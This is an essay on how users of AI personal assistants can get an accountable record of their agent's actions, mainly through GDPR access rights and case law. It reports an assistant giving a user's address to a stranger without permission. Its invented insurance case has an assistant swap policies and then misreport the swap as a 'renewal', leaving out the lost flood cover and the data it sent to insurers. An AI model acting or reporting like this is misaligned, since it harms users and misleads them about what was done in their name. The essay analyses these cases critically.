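# Giving users an accountable record of what their AI agent did

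## Records an assistant leaves when it acts for someone

A personal AI assistant is software in which an AI model carries out tasks for a user by operating other programs. It reads and sends mail, fills in forms on websites and pays with the user's card. Unlike earlier chatbots, which only answered questions, it acts for the user, often with little or no approval of each step, and it may do so for months. The user therefore needs a way to find out afterwards what it did. The company that runs the assistant (the provider) keeps records of this, and so do the shops, banks and insurers the assistant deals with. Users can rely on some of these records more than others. The term "action history" here means the record of the assistant's actions that the user can see, whichever of these sources it draws on.

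### How an assistant carries out a task

An assistant's work starts with an instruction, which can be a single errand or a standing order to monitor the household bills. The software passes the instruction to the model along with descriptions of the tools it may use, the permissions the user has set, and notes about the user from earlier sessions. The model then writes a plan, sometimes as an explicit list and sometimes as a few lines of working text before the first action.

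The model produces only text, so it cannot send an email by itself. It can write a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a mail tool and gives a recipient, a subject and a message. The surrounding software checks the call against the permissions, carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, such as a confirmation, the contents of a web page or an error message. The model reads the result and writes the next call. A small errand may take a handful of these rounds and a long project may take hundreds.

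When the model has no more calls to make, it writes a report to the user. Nothing in the loop forces that report to match the calls. The model generates it like any other text, from whatever part of the session is still in its input. In a long session that may be much less than the whole, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes the earlier parts of the session and the software replaces them with the summary. If the summary leaves out an action, the model no longer has a record of it, though the software may still have one.

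After a session ends, only the saved conversation, any saved files the assistant made, and saved notes on the user and past work carry over. The software gives the assistant some of those notes at the start of the next session, so a remark made in the summer can affect a purchase in the autumn.

### Dots and Muse

The two best-known products of this kind in late 2026 are OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. OpenAI launched Dots on September 29 and describes them in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot starts with context from the user's ChatGPT memory and keeps working between conversations, and that the user chooses what it may do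 alone. Since December 2, a dot can also sign in to websites with saved passwords. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

*OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that Muse, like Dot, can access emails, logins and calendar events. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, the reviewer let Muse search his inbox. Muse found an important message he had missed and drafted a reply, which he edited with Muse before it sent the email. TechSpot describes a case in which Muse, without permission, gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace and invited that person over.

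OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT as a whole, which is only an upper limit on the number who use Dots, because Dots come only with certain plans. OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers of the cheaper Plus plan on December 2, and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announces their extension to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

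These assistants do much of their work without a new request. OpenAI advertises a dot that notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, or notices that a television the user bought has become cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves. According to OpenAI, as reported by TechSpot, a dot uses read-only tools for unrequested research, so it cannot send messages or alter an app, and any follow-up action goes through a separate check. A dot asks before making a payment or booking, and the user has to take over for the most sensitive steps, such as a money transfer. With ChatGPT Wallet, the payment service for US subscribers, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. But Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI intends to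 give the agents more control over time.

### An invented example: the home insurance

The following case and the assistant in it are invented. The assistant may buy and cancel contracts without asking first, so its permissions are looser than those OpenAI describes for Dots.

Suppose that in June Anna, a user in an EU country, connects her mail, calendar and payment card to the assistant. Some weeks later she remarks in a chat that her insurance has gone up again. From that one remark the assistant infers that she prefers cheaper premiums, and saves the preference. In September, with her home policy about to run out, it acts on the saved preference. It finds her claims history in her mail and sends it to two insurers, then buys a new home policy from one of them and cancels the old policy. Unlike the old policy, the new one does not cover flood damage. The only line about the change in the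 assistant's weekly summary is "Renewed your home insurance and saved €84". Anna reads it and is pleased. In December water gets into the ground floor, she files a claim, and the insurer refuses it.

An approval screen might not have prevented this, because it would have shown the user the price and the problem was with the cover. A user who sees "home insurance" and a lower total has no particular reason to ask about floods.

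### Four records of the same events

By December, Anna's September purchase has left traces in four kinds of record.

The **execution log** is a list of tool calls and their results, which the surrounding software writes as it carries out the calls. In Anna's case it would contain the search of her mailbox, both messages to the insurers with their attachments, the payment and the cancellation, each with a time. Because the model does not write the log, a mistake in the model's account of the work does not carry over into it. The provider holds the log, can shorten or delete it, and largely decides how long to keep it. There are reasons to keep it only briefly, since a log that includes results also includes the text of private mail, and storing it costs money and creates risk.

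Users seldom see the log itself. The closest equivalent in Dots is the Activity view. According to the help pages Xcelcor consulted, it lists the dot's tasks and shows each step the dot took in a task the user selects. The value of this action history as evidence depends on whether the software copies the steps from the log or the model writes them afterwards.

The **agent report** is the model's own text about what it did, here the line in the weekly summary. It stays in the chat or the user's inbox for as long as she keeps it. The model could write a different one if asked again in December. A report is faithful if the log supports every claim in it and it leaves out nothing that would change the user's judgement. Anna's summary fails on both counts. "Renewed" is an overclaim, a statement that work was done when the log shows it was not. The assistant actually bought a different contract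 from a different company. The lost flood cover and the two mailings of her claims history are omissions. The €84 may well be correct. Most measurements so far of how often reports go wrong in these ways come from coding agents, not from assistants that buy insurance.

The **memory store** holds what the assistant keeps about the user and past work between sessions. Anna's contains a note that she prefers cheaper premiums. Such notes need not come from anything she typed, since OpenAI states that ChatGPT may, where permitted, create new memories while it uses connected apps. The provider holds the store, and the user's control over it varies even within one company's products. In ChatGPT, Anna can delete a saved memory, though deleting the chat it came from does not necessarily remove it. In Dots, according to wording quoted by Xcelcor, users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify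 individual dot memories". An entry can stay for years if nobody removes it. Once a saved memory is deleted, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days. Under those terms, if Anna had deleted the note behind the purchase in early October, it could have been unrecoverable by December.

**Outside parties** also keep records. The bank has the card payment, the new insurer has the application and the policy, the old insurer has the cancellation, and the insurer that wasn't chosen has a claims history from someone who never became its customer. Neither the assistant nor its provider can rewrite these records, which makes them the best check on the other three. They also tend to last for years, because tax, accounting and anti-money-laundering rules require many businesses to keep them. But each covers only one party's dealings, and none contains the reason for the purchase.

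These records may not even show that an assistant was involved. TechSpot reports that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, saying the agent did not identify itself properly. An order from an unidentified agent looks like the customer's own order in the shop's files. Two developments may help. OpenAI wants payment systems to recognise legitimate purchases by agents, and Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that dots will soon have their own email addresses. An insurer could then tell the assistant's mail from Anna's. But mail that the assistant sends from Anna's account normally leaves a copy in her "sent" folder, and mail from a separate address might not.

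| Record | Who writes it | Who holds it | Who can change it | How long it tends to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution log | The software around the model | The provider | The provider | As long as the provider chooses |
| Agent report | The model | The provider, and the user if it arrives by mail | The user can delete it; the model can write a new version | As long as the chat or message |
| Memory store | Mostly the model, from chats and connected apps | The provider | The provider and the assistant; the user in some products | Until someone deletes the entry |
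| Records of outside parties | Banks, shops, insurers | The same parties | The same parties | Often years |

### What makes a record accountable

From here on, an action history counts as accountable if the user can check it and someone must answer for it. The user checks a record by comparing it with something the record's author did not produce. Someone answers for the record if they owe the user a reply when she asks what happened, and face some consequence if the reply is missing or wrong. Either condition can hold without the other. For example, a provider might publish a flawless log but owe nobody an explanation of it, or might be fully liable for a purchase that no surviving record describes.

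A chat transcript is the record most users have, and on its own it meets neither condition. It contains the user's messages and the model's replies, so its only account of the assistant's actions is the model's own, and rereading it can't verify that account. If Anna scrolls back to September, she will find the same line about €84. The transcript may also omit much of the work, since some assistants act between conversations. Some products show tool calls within the chat, which makes the transcript partly an execution log and far more useful, but it still fails the second condition. The model that wrote "renewed" cannot owe Anna anything, and the transcript does not establish whether the provider, either insurer or Anna herself has to answer for the purchase, which depends on law and contract.

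The European Union law that bears most directly on such records is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It governs personal data, meaning any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. That person is called the data subject. The controller is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process the data, and must answer the data subject's requests about it. Anna's claims history is personal data, and so is the note on cheaper premiums, although she didn't write it. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists the purposes for which the company uses personal data, such as providing, analysing and maintaining its services. Setting such purposes makes a company a controller. The same data can have several controllers. Each of the two insurers decides for itself what to do with the claims history it received, so each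 is a controller of its own copy.

### What Anna needs to find out

When the refusal arrives, Anna has the weekly summary, a card statement and whatever is left in her mailbox. To decide whether to complain, to whom and about what, she needs answers to these questions:

- What did the assistant do in September, in what order, and did it do anything else that the summary leaves out?
- Did it open the new policy document before it paid, and was the missing flood cover in the text it received?
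- Why did it look for a cheaper policy at all? Which saved note did it use, and which remark did that note come from?
- Which setting or approval of hers allowed it to buy one contract and cancel another?
- What exactly did the two insurers receive, and does the one she has no contract with still have it?
- Does the execution log from September still exist, is it complete, and could anyone have altered it since?
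- Who has to give her these answers, and what can she do if they refuse?

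## What the right of access gives the user

Article 15 of the GDPR gives every person the right to ask a controller whether it processes personal data about them, and to get those data along with certain information about their use. For Anna it is the most direct legal route to what her assistant did in September. She doesn't need a lawyer for it, and she doesn't have to show first that anything went wrong. How much she gets depends on which of the provider's records count as her personal data and on whether those records still exist in December. (The provider is not the controller of everything the assistant touches, but assume here that it is the controller of the execution log.)

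### What the provider must hand over

The European Data Protection Board is the body in which Europe's data protection authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR. The EDPB's *Right of access* (2025), a short guide for organisations, divides the right into confirmation that the controller processes the person's data, access to the data, and information about the processing. Applied to an action history, the elements look like this:

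| Part of Article 15 | What the controller must give | What that means for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | A yes or no on whether it processes data about her | Little news from the provider, but useful from the insurer she has no contract with |
| (1)(a) | The purposes of the processing | Why the provider keeps the log and the note on cheaper premiums |
| (1)(b) | The categories of data | For example messages, payment details, inferred preferences |
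| (1)(c) | The recipients or categories of recipient | The two insurers, and companies that process data for the provider |
| (1)(d) | The planned storage period, or the criteria for setting it | How long the September log will last |
| (1)(e) and (f) | Notice of her rights to correction, erasure, restriction and objection, and of her right to complain to an authority | How to have the note on cheaper premiums corrected |
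| (1)(g) | Any available information on the source of data that the controller did not collect from her | Which chat the note came from, if the provider kept the link |
| (3) | A copy of the data | The log entries, as far as they are her personal data |

Article 15(1) also has a point (h), on the logic behind certain automated decisions, which raises questions of its own.

Point (a) may not tell Anna why the assistant looked for a cheaper policy, because a provider can truthfully answer that it processes her data to provide the service. Point (g) could help her more. The better reading seems to be that she never supplied the preference in the note and can ask where it came from. A provider might object that its own software produced the note from a remark she made, so there is no outside source to name. Even if she can ask, the provider only has to disclose information it has. If the software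 saved the note without a link to the chat, the provider has no source to disclose.

Under Article 12, the provider must answer without undue delay and within one month, so if Anna writes on 10 December, the answer is due by 10 January. For a complex request, the provider can take two more months, until 10 March, but it must tell her so within the first month. If it refuses, it must also give its reasons within the first month and tell her that she can complain to an authority or go to court.

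Anna can ask in any form and doesn't have to explain why. She could arguably even ask in the chat with the assistant, since the EDPB expects organisations to redirect a request that reaches the wrong contact point, but an email to the provider's privacy address gives her better proof that she asked. The first copy is free. If she asks electronically, the provider must answer in a commonly used electronic form and in clear and plain language. The provider can use a download tool in her account if the tool delivers everything. The EDPB says people should receive the actual data, "not just summaries", so a provider can't meet the request by having the model write a new account of September.

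If the provider deletes its logs on a schedule, some may be gone before the three months are up. The EDPB's full guidelines on access, adopted in 2023, bar a controller from erasing or changing data to avoid a request. Anna can also use the same email to ask for restriction under Article 18, which lets her have the provider keep data that it no longer needs but she needs for a legal claim.

### Whether the log is Anna's personal data

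Because an execution log describes what software did, a provider might argue that it is about the provider's own system and not about Anna. To show that the log is personal data under the GDPR, Anna has to establish that it is information, that it can be traced to her, and that it relates to her. Nobody is likely to dispute that the log can be traced to her, because the provider stores it under her account. The other two points depend mostly on two judgments of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

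In Nowak (C-434/16), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked the accountants' institute for his script. The institute refused, and the Irish data protection commissioner agreed that an exam script was not personal data. In 2017 the Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It reasoned that "any information" includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, and that information relates to a person when its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The comments expressed the examiner's thoughts, but they were about Nowak. By the same reasoning, a record can relate to Anna even if the assistant performed every act in it.

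YS (C-141/12), decided in 2014, is more favourable to providers. Applicants for Dutch residence permits had asked for the internal memo in which a case officer set out the facts and a legal analysis of their case. The Court held that the facts about an applicant in the memo were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. The analysis was at most information about how the authority understood and applied the law, and an applicant could not check its accuracy and have it corrected, as they could with a date of birth. Nowak did not overrule YS, so some parts of a log can be personal data while other parts of the same log are not.

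Most tool calls relate to Anna. The call that mailed her claims history does so by its content, the payment by its effect on her account, and the search for home policies by its purpose. An entry that records only a server error or a software version is about the system. The insurer's general terms, which the assistant may have downloaded before it paid, are harder to classify. In Nowak the Court noted that the exam questions, as such, were not the candidate's personal data, and terms that an insurer offers to everybody look similar. The text of the terms alone probably isn't about Anna, but the entry showing that the assistant opened them for her at a certain minute is.

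Intermediate reasoning text is text the model writes for itself between calls. Suppose it wrote in September that the user cares about price, that the new policy was €84 cheaper, and that the missing flood cover was acceptable for someone on the third floor. The statements about Anna, including the false one about her floor, are personal data even under YS. Whether the model's weighing of price against cover is also personal data depends on the comparison one draws. It is more like the examiner's comments, because the model was judging what would suit Anna, and she is well placed to check and correct that judgement. A provider would compare it to the case officer's analysis, but the officer was applying general law. The argument for access seems stronger, though neither case concerned text written by a machine.

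The saved preference is the easiest case after the tool calls. It is an opinion about Anna, and the right of access covers it even though a program formed it and it may be wrong. The EDPB's 2023 guidelines expressly include inferred data, such as the results of personalisation, in what a controller must provide.

As with the log, only some internal risk scores are about Anna. If the provider's software estimated the chance that her payment was fraudulent, the score is an assessment of her transaction and can determine whether the payment goes through. A fixed rating that treats every contract cancellation as high-risk is the same for all users and contains nothing about her. Even when a score is about her, the provider may invoke trade secrets or other people's rights against giving her a copy, but according to the EDPB it cannot use them to withhold everything.

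### What a copy has to contain

In F.F. (C-487/21), a man asked CRIF, a company that supplies information on people's creditworthiness, for a copy of his data, including emails and database extracts that contained it. CRIF sent him a summary list of the data. The Court held in 2023 that a copy means an accurate and intelligible reproduction of all the personal data. The right is to the data, not to documents as such, but the controller must supply extracts from documents or databases, or even whole documents, if the person can't effectively exercise their GDPR rights without them.

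The Court added that context is essential where a controller has generated data from other data, or where an empty field is itself informative. Anna's problem is similar. If the new insurer's quote had a blank where the old policy listed flood cover, she could understand the blank only by reading the rest of the quote. She has a good argument for getting the whole quote as the assistant received it, and perhaps the passage of the general terms that explains it. The weak point in her argument is that the Court requires her to need the extract to exercise her rights under the GDPR, such as checking whether the data about her are correct, and winning a dispute over flood damage is not one of those rights.

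Pankki S (C-579/21) is the ruling that comes closest to covering an action history. A man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank learned that colleagues had looked at his customer file in late 2013, during an internal audit. He asked who had looked, exactly when, and why. In 2023 the Court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations, but not to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights effectively. Even then, the employees' own rights had to be taken into account.

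Anna can use this for the September search of her mailbox. If the log contains the information, she can ask when the assistant opened her claims history and for what purpose, which is far more specific than "to provide the service". The bank's reason for withholding names mostly doesn't apply when a program opened the records. But the ruling concerned people, so it doesn't establish that she has a right to know which program or model version it was.

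The leading case on disclosures to outsiders is Österreichische Post (C-154/21). A customer asked the Austrian postal company who had received his data. The company listed only categories of recipients, including advertisers, IT companies, charities and political parties. In January 2023 the Court held that a controller must identify the actual recipients if the person asks for them. The controller may give categories instead only if it cannot identify the recipients, or if it shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

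So the provider has to name both insurers, not just say that Anna's data went to "insurance partners." Once Anna knows the name of the insurer she never joined, she can send it an access request and find out whether it still has her claims history. The copy of her data, in this case the two outgoing messages and their attachments, shows what each insurer received.

### Asking because of a dispute

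Anna wants the log because an insurer has refused her claim. Under the Court's ruling in FT v DW (C-307/22), her reason does not have to concern data protection. In that case, a German patient who suspected mistakes in his dental treatment asked the dentist for a copy of his records so that he could hold her liable. She wanted him to pay for it, as German law allowed. In October 2023 the Court held that the first copy is free even if the patient wants it for a purpose unrelated to data protection, because the GDPR does not require him to give a reason. He could also have full copies of documents in the file if he needed them to check that the data were accurate and complete.

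Under that ruling, Anna can write openly that she is considering a complaint against the provider. She does not need to pretend that her motive is privacy.

The Court limited the right of access on 19 March 2026 in Brillen Rottler (C-526/24). A man living in Austria had signed up for a German optician's newsletter and asked for access to his data thirteen days later. The company refused. It argued, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access*, that he systematically subscribed to newsletters, asked for access and then demanded compensation for the refusal. The Court held that a controller may refuse even a first request as excessive if the person made it solely to seek compensation for an alleged GDPR breach. Inside Privacy's *EU court defines limits to the GDPR right of access* reports that the nature of the request counts as well as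 the number of requests.

The controller must prove abusive intent, and Greenberg Traurig's *First Request for Access May Be Rejected as Abusive Under GDPR* calls that burden high. Media reports or blog posts about someone's serial requests are relevant evidence. According to datenschutz notizen's *When access requests become abusive*, few controllers are likely to meet the threshold. The local court in Arnsberg, which had referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, has nevertheless found an access request abusive on its facts, as VerkehrsRundschau's *DSGVO-Auskunftsersuchen* reports.

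Unlike the newsletter subscriber, Anna has used the assistant for months, has suffered a loss, and wants to know what happened. The ruling also helps her because the Court confirmed that a breach of Article 15 can in itself give rise to a claim for damages, as E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages* points out. A provider that ignores her request therefore risks a damages claim as well as a letter from an authority.

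### Why portability reaches less

Article 20 gives people a separate right to take their data elsewhere. They can demand the data in a structured, machine-readable format and, where technically feasible, have the controller send it directly to another controller. This would help a user who wants to switch assistants or run a program over the log to look for omissions.

But the right to portability covers only data that the person has "provided" to the controller, and only where the controller relies on consent or a contract and processes the data by automated means. In guidelines that the EDPB has endorsed, Europe's data protection authorities read "provided" to include what a service observes as someone uses it, such as a search history, but not what it infers. Anna could take her chats with her, but she could not use this right to demand the note on cheaper premiums, a risk score, or security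 logs that the provider keeps on the basis of its legitimate interests. It is unclear whether the right covers the tool calls. They resemble an observed activity log, but most of the activity was the assistant's, and Anna may not have been using the service at the time. None of these distinctions matters under Article 15, so she should ask for access first and use portability to get a better file format.

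### What regulators found in 2024

In 2024, 30 authorities jointly checked how well controllers follow these rules, mostly by questionnaire, and 1,185 controllers answered. Around two thirds of the authorities rated compliance between average and high, according to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right of access by controllers* (2025). Larger organisations and those that received many requests tended to do better, which is mildly encouraging for users of the big assistants. Eleven authorities opened new formal investigations.

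These results rest largely on what controllers reported about themselves, and the questionnaire did not target AI assistants or any other particular sector. The faults the authorities found are more informative than the overall rating, because several of them would directly affect a user's access to an action history. Some controllers did not know which of their databases to search. An assistant may keep logs, memories, chats and browser sessions in different systems, so a provider that searches only the obvious one could miss the September purchase. Some controllers gave general information that was not tailored to the person, and some made people specify their requests when the law did not require it. The EDPB reminded controllers that they must record exactly to whom they disclose data, so that they can name the actual recipients.

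### The Digital Omnibus

The right of access may soon get narrower. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. It would amend Article 12(5) to let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A controller would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive, rather than full proof. The Commission also wanted to treat overly broad and undifferentiated requests as excessive.

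This would be in tension with FT v DW, where the patient's purpose was something other than protecting his data. The proposed text requires abuse, so a provider could not refuse Anna just because she mentioned the flood. But it would give the provider room to argue that a request is abusive, and a user who doesn't yet know what the log contains can hardly avoid making a broad request.

The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council, have reworked the clause. According to the *Assessment of the first draft* by EDRi, an association of digital rights groups, their first draft removed the "reasonable grounds to believe" and allowed refusal "where an abusive intention on the part of the data subject can be demonstrated". A later draft, the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, kept the focus on intention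 and put the burden of proof on the controller. Its examples of abuse include making a request solely to get compensation for an alleged infringement, offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit, and using a right with the intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". The last example could cause trouble for Anna, since a company facing a lawsuit may see any search for evidence as an attempt to do that.

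The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the position would make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, but that the Council's press release leaves open how far this goes. The June wording therefore shows where the talks are heading, but it is not the final clause. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) notes that the governments left the definition of personal data unchanged. The argument about whether the log is Anna's personal data would therefore not have to start again.

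None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and negotiations can begin only once the Parliament has agreed on its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects it to do so in February. A joint draft report by two parliamentary committees, published in June, largely preserves the existing safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

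Business groups' main argument is cost. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* complains of overlapping and contradictory rules and urges governments not to weaken the package, and the Commission estimates that the whole package could save up to €5 billion by 2029. On access, Mondaq's *DSAR abuse after Brillen Rottler* describes a rise in requests made for tactical leverage and doubts that the Court's ruling will help companies much in ordinary cases. The complaint has merit, because a request that takes one email to send can take days to answer. Yet the authorities who ran the 2024 check were surprised by how many controllers had received very few requests in 2023, although they suspected that some had failed to recognise the requests they got.

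As EDRi summarises their joint opinion, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor want a refusal for abusive intent to require clear evidence and written reasons, and they want authorities to be able to review it. They also want the law to confirm that nobody has to justify a request. EDRi itself wants no change to Article 12(5). If the article is changed, EDRi asks for a sentence stating that a request is not abusive just because it is broad or exploratory, since people can't know in advance what a company holds about them.

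Trade unions have the most concrete evidence. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed amendments to four past workplace cases. In one case, six Uber drivers had used access requests to find out how the platform's systems matched, priced and rated their work. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber, and in a similar case its competitor Ola, to disclose specified data. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec argue that under the amendments a platform could resist such requests by saying that the drivers were gathering evidence for an employment dispute.

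The exercise is hypothetical, and it fits the Commission's purpose test better than the Council's narrower test of intention. But the drivers were in much the same position as Anna. The company held all the records of what its software had done to them, and without access they had little evidence to take to court.

### What Article 15 leaves out

The right of access covers only data that exist when the request arrives. If the provider never logged which policy documents the assistant opened, Article 15 doesn't oblige it to reconstruct that record. If the provider deleted the September log in November under its ordinary deletion schedule, a request in December comes too late. Recital 64 of the GDPR advises controllers not to keep personal data solely to answer possible requests.

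Recipients are a partial exception. In Rijkeboer (C-553/07), decided in 2009 under the older data protection directive, a resident of Rotterdam asked to whom the city had disclosed his data over the previous two years. The city had kept that information for only one year, though it stored the underlying data for much longer. The Court held that such a short period was not a fair balance unless longer storage would burden the controller excessively. Together with the EDPB's reminder that controllers must record their recipients, the ruling gives Anna a fair argument that the provider should still be able to name both insurers in December, even if the rest of the log is gone. It gives her no similar argument for the model's reasoning or the web pages it read.

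Article 15 also doesn't require the provider to arrange the data as a history. To make its answer intelligible, the provider may have to explain codes and give enough context to make sense of an entry, but it doesn't have to put the remark about premiums, the saved note, the two mailings, the purchase and the cancellation in one sequence. It could lawfully send Anna a chat export, a list of memories and several thousand log entries in separate files. She would then have to work out that a line in the July chat led to a payment in September.

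## Who must answer a request, and whose data the record holds

An access request works only if it reaches a controller. Anna's provider might reply that it only followed her instructions and that she made the decisions about her mail. If her employer had supplied the assistant, she would have to write to someone else, and if she had run it on her own laptop, there might be nobody to write to. Whoever holds the log must also consider the rights of the other people in it, such as relatives, sellers and insurance staff.

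### How the GDPR identifies the controller

A company is the controller under Article 4(7) if it in fact decides why and how to process personal data, whatever a contract calls it. A company that processes data only on a controller's behalf is a processor. The controller must answer access requests, and the processor must help it do so. A processor that starts to set its own purposes for processing counts as a controller for that processing.

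Under the EDPB's guidelines on these roles, only the controller may decide which data to process, about whom, for how long, and who may receive them. A processor may choose technical details, such as which database to use. So a company that decides what goes into an execution log and when to delete it looks like the controller of that log, even if a user started the task.

One company can also have different roles at different stages. In Fashion ID (C-40/17), a German online shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site. The Court of Justice held in 2019 that the shop and Facebook were joint controllers for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but the shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with it afterwards. When companies are joint controllers, Article 26 lets a person send the request to either.

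Data protection authorities disagree about how much harder agents make it to identify who must answer a request. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), advises organisations to ask what role each company would have if a person did the same work without an agent. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, by contrast, lists unclear roles along the supply chain among the new risks of agents, in a report it describes as its early thoughts. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note by the French advisory council CIANum and France's data protection authority (CNIL), warns that people may not know which agent collected their data, where it stored the data or which controller to ask.

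The Spanish method seems right as law. But it assumes that somebody already knows which companies took part, and a user often doesn't.

### Four ways to run an assistant

The provider of a hosted assistant like Anna's makes those decisions about the log, so it is the log's controller and she can ask it for access. The provider's best counterargument is that Anna set the purpose of the errands themselves, because she wanted cheaper premiums, and it only supplied the means. The AEPD seems to support this, since it says a company that supplies a whole agent as a service is a processor. However, it wrote for organisations that deploy agents and expressly excluded domestic use. Unlike Anna, an organisation can negotiate a contract and set retention periods.

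The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the same UK report, supports the opposite conclusion for consumers. It argues that members of the public are unlikely to have the knowledge to govern an agent, so suppliers must build in good governance before they sell one. Even if a court accepted the provider's argument about the errands, that argument would not cover a log the provider keeps for its own security and debugging.

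If Anna's employer had supplied the assistant, the employer would normally be the controller and the provider its processor. The log might sit on the provider's servers, in the employer's systems or in both. Anna would send her request to her employer, and the provider would have to help. If the provider also used the logs to train its models for its own purposes, she could ask it directly about that use. One drawback of this arrangement is that her employer could read her claims history. The AEPD warns that logs about users can turn into "hyper-surveillance".

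Customers also have rights against the employer. The AEPD suggests that if an employee's agent opened a customer's file, the customer could make a "duly justified" access request for the employee's prompts. That wording fits badly with FT v DW, under which nobody has to give a reason for requesting access. The AEPD may have been thinking of the limits on naming staff in the Finnish bank case.

When an open-source agent runs on the user's own computer, the user holds the log and can read all of it without asking anyone. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw, which appeared in November 2025, as an agent of this kind. The developers of such software don't become controllers merely by publishing code that others run. But the insurer or a court may give the log little weight, because the user could have edited it and no provider is accountable for its contents.

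Often only part of a "local" system runs on the user's own device, though. OpenClaw's agents use a language model such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). If that model runs on its maker's servers, the maker receives whatever the agent sends it, which can include the text of private mail. The user can ask the maker what it kept, but not for a history of the agent's actions, since the maker may never have seen a payment go through. The maker's terms may also call it a processor for the account holder. A private user would then, oddly, be instructing a processor without being subject to the GDPR herself.

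Users have the most trouble following what happened when their agent hands work to another company's agent. Suppose Anna's assistant had asked a comparison site's agent to collect the quotes. Her provider's log would contain the message her assistant sent and the answer it received, and the site's log would contain everything in between. If the site decides for itself what to do with her claims history, it is a separate controller and she has to send it a separate request.

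In an example from the AEPD, a clinic's agent sends patients' data to their insurer, and both organisations are controllers. But these roles can change. Navaie's *From Rights to Runtime* uses the example of an AI travel agent. The company that runs it is the controller for planning and booking, the payment service is a processor, and an outside aggregator becomes a controller if it adds its own purposes. Navaie recommends that the company map these roles to the actual workflow as well as to its contracts.

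Without such a map, Anna has to ask her provider who received her data and then write to each recipient. This fails if one of the other agents existed only during the task and its operator kept no log.

| Set-up | Who usually holds the log | Whom the user can ask |
|---|---|---|
| The provider hosts the assistant | The provider | The provider |
| An employer supplies it | The employer, its provider, or both | The employer, and the provider about any use for its own purposes |
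| Open-source agent on the user's computer | The user; the model's maker may hold the text it received | Nobody for the log; the model's maker for what it kept |
| One agent hands work to another company's agent | Each company holds its own part | Each controller separately, or either one if they are joint controllers |

### When a private user falls outside the GDPR

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR excludes processing by a natural person "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Recital 18 gives correspondence and keeping addresses as examples. Anna therefore needs no legal basis to read her sister's emails, and she doesn't have to answer an access request from her sister.

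The Court reads this household exemption narrowly. In Lindqvist (C-101/01), a volunteer at a Swedish church had written a web page about her colleagues that mentioned one colleague's injured foot. The Court held in 2003 that publishing data to an indefinite number of people is not a household activity. In Ryneš (C-212/13), a Czech man had put up a camera to protect his home after attacks on it. In 2014 the Court held that the exemption did not cover him because the camera also filmed the public footpath.

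By that standard, Anna should be exempt when her assistant sorts her mail or arranges her home insurance. The exemption would not cover a public post in which the assistant described her neighbours, or its work on the customer list of her side business. It is less clear whether she would be exempt if the assistant published something she hadn't asked it to. The household exemption depends on the nature of a person's activity, and neither case involved software that chooses some of the steps itself.

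The exemption covers Anna but not her provider. Under Recital 18, the GDPR applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing, so her sister can turn to the provider if it hosts the assistant. If Anna ran an open-source agent with an outside model, her sister could turn only to the model's maker. If the model also ran on Anna's laptop, Anna would have the most control over the record, but her sister and other correspondents would have nobody to turn to.

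The GDPR never gave Anna's sister a right to object to Anna reading her letters, which seems fair for a single letter. But an agent can search ten years of mail in minutes and keep notes on everyone in it, which goes far beyond keeping an address book. Security is a more immediate worry. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, warned in February against OpenClaw and similar agents because they risk data breaches and account takeovers. If an attacker gets into such an agent, Anna's correspondents have their messages leaked too, and they may have no controller to complain about.

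The guidance barely covers the exemption. The AEPD notes only that domestic use may raise its own compliance questions. The ICO recognises that personal assistants may need information about the people their users deal with, but expects most people to get their assistants from outside providers and doesn't discuss the exemption.

### Other people's data in the log

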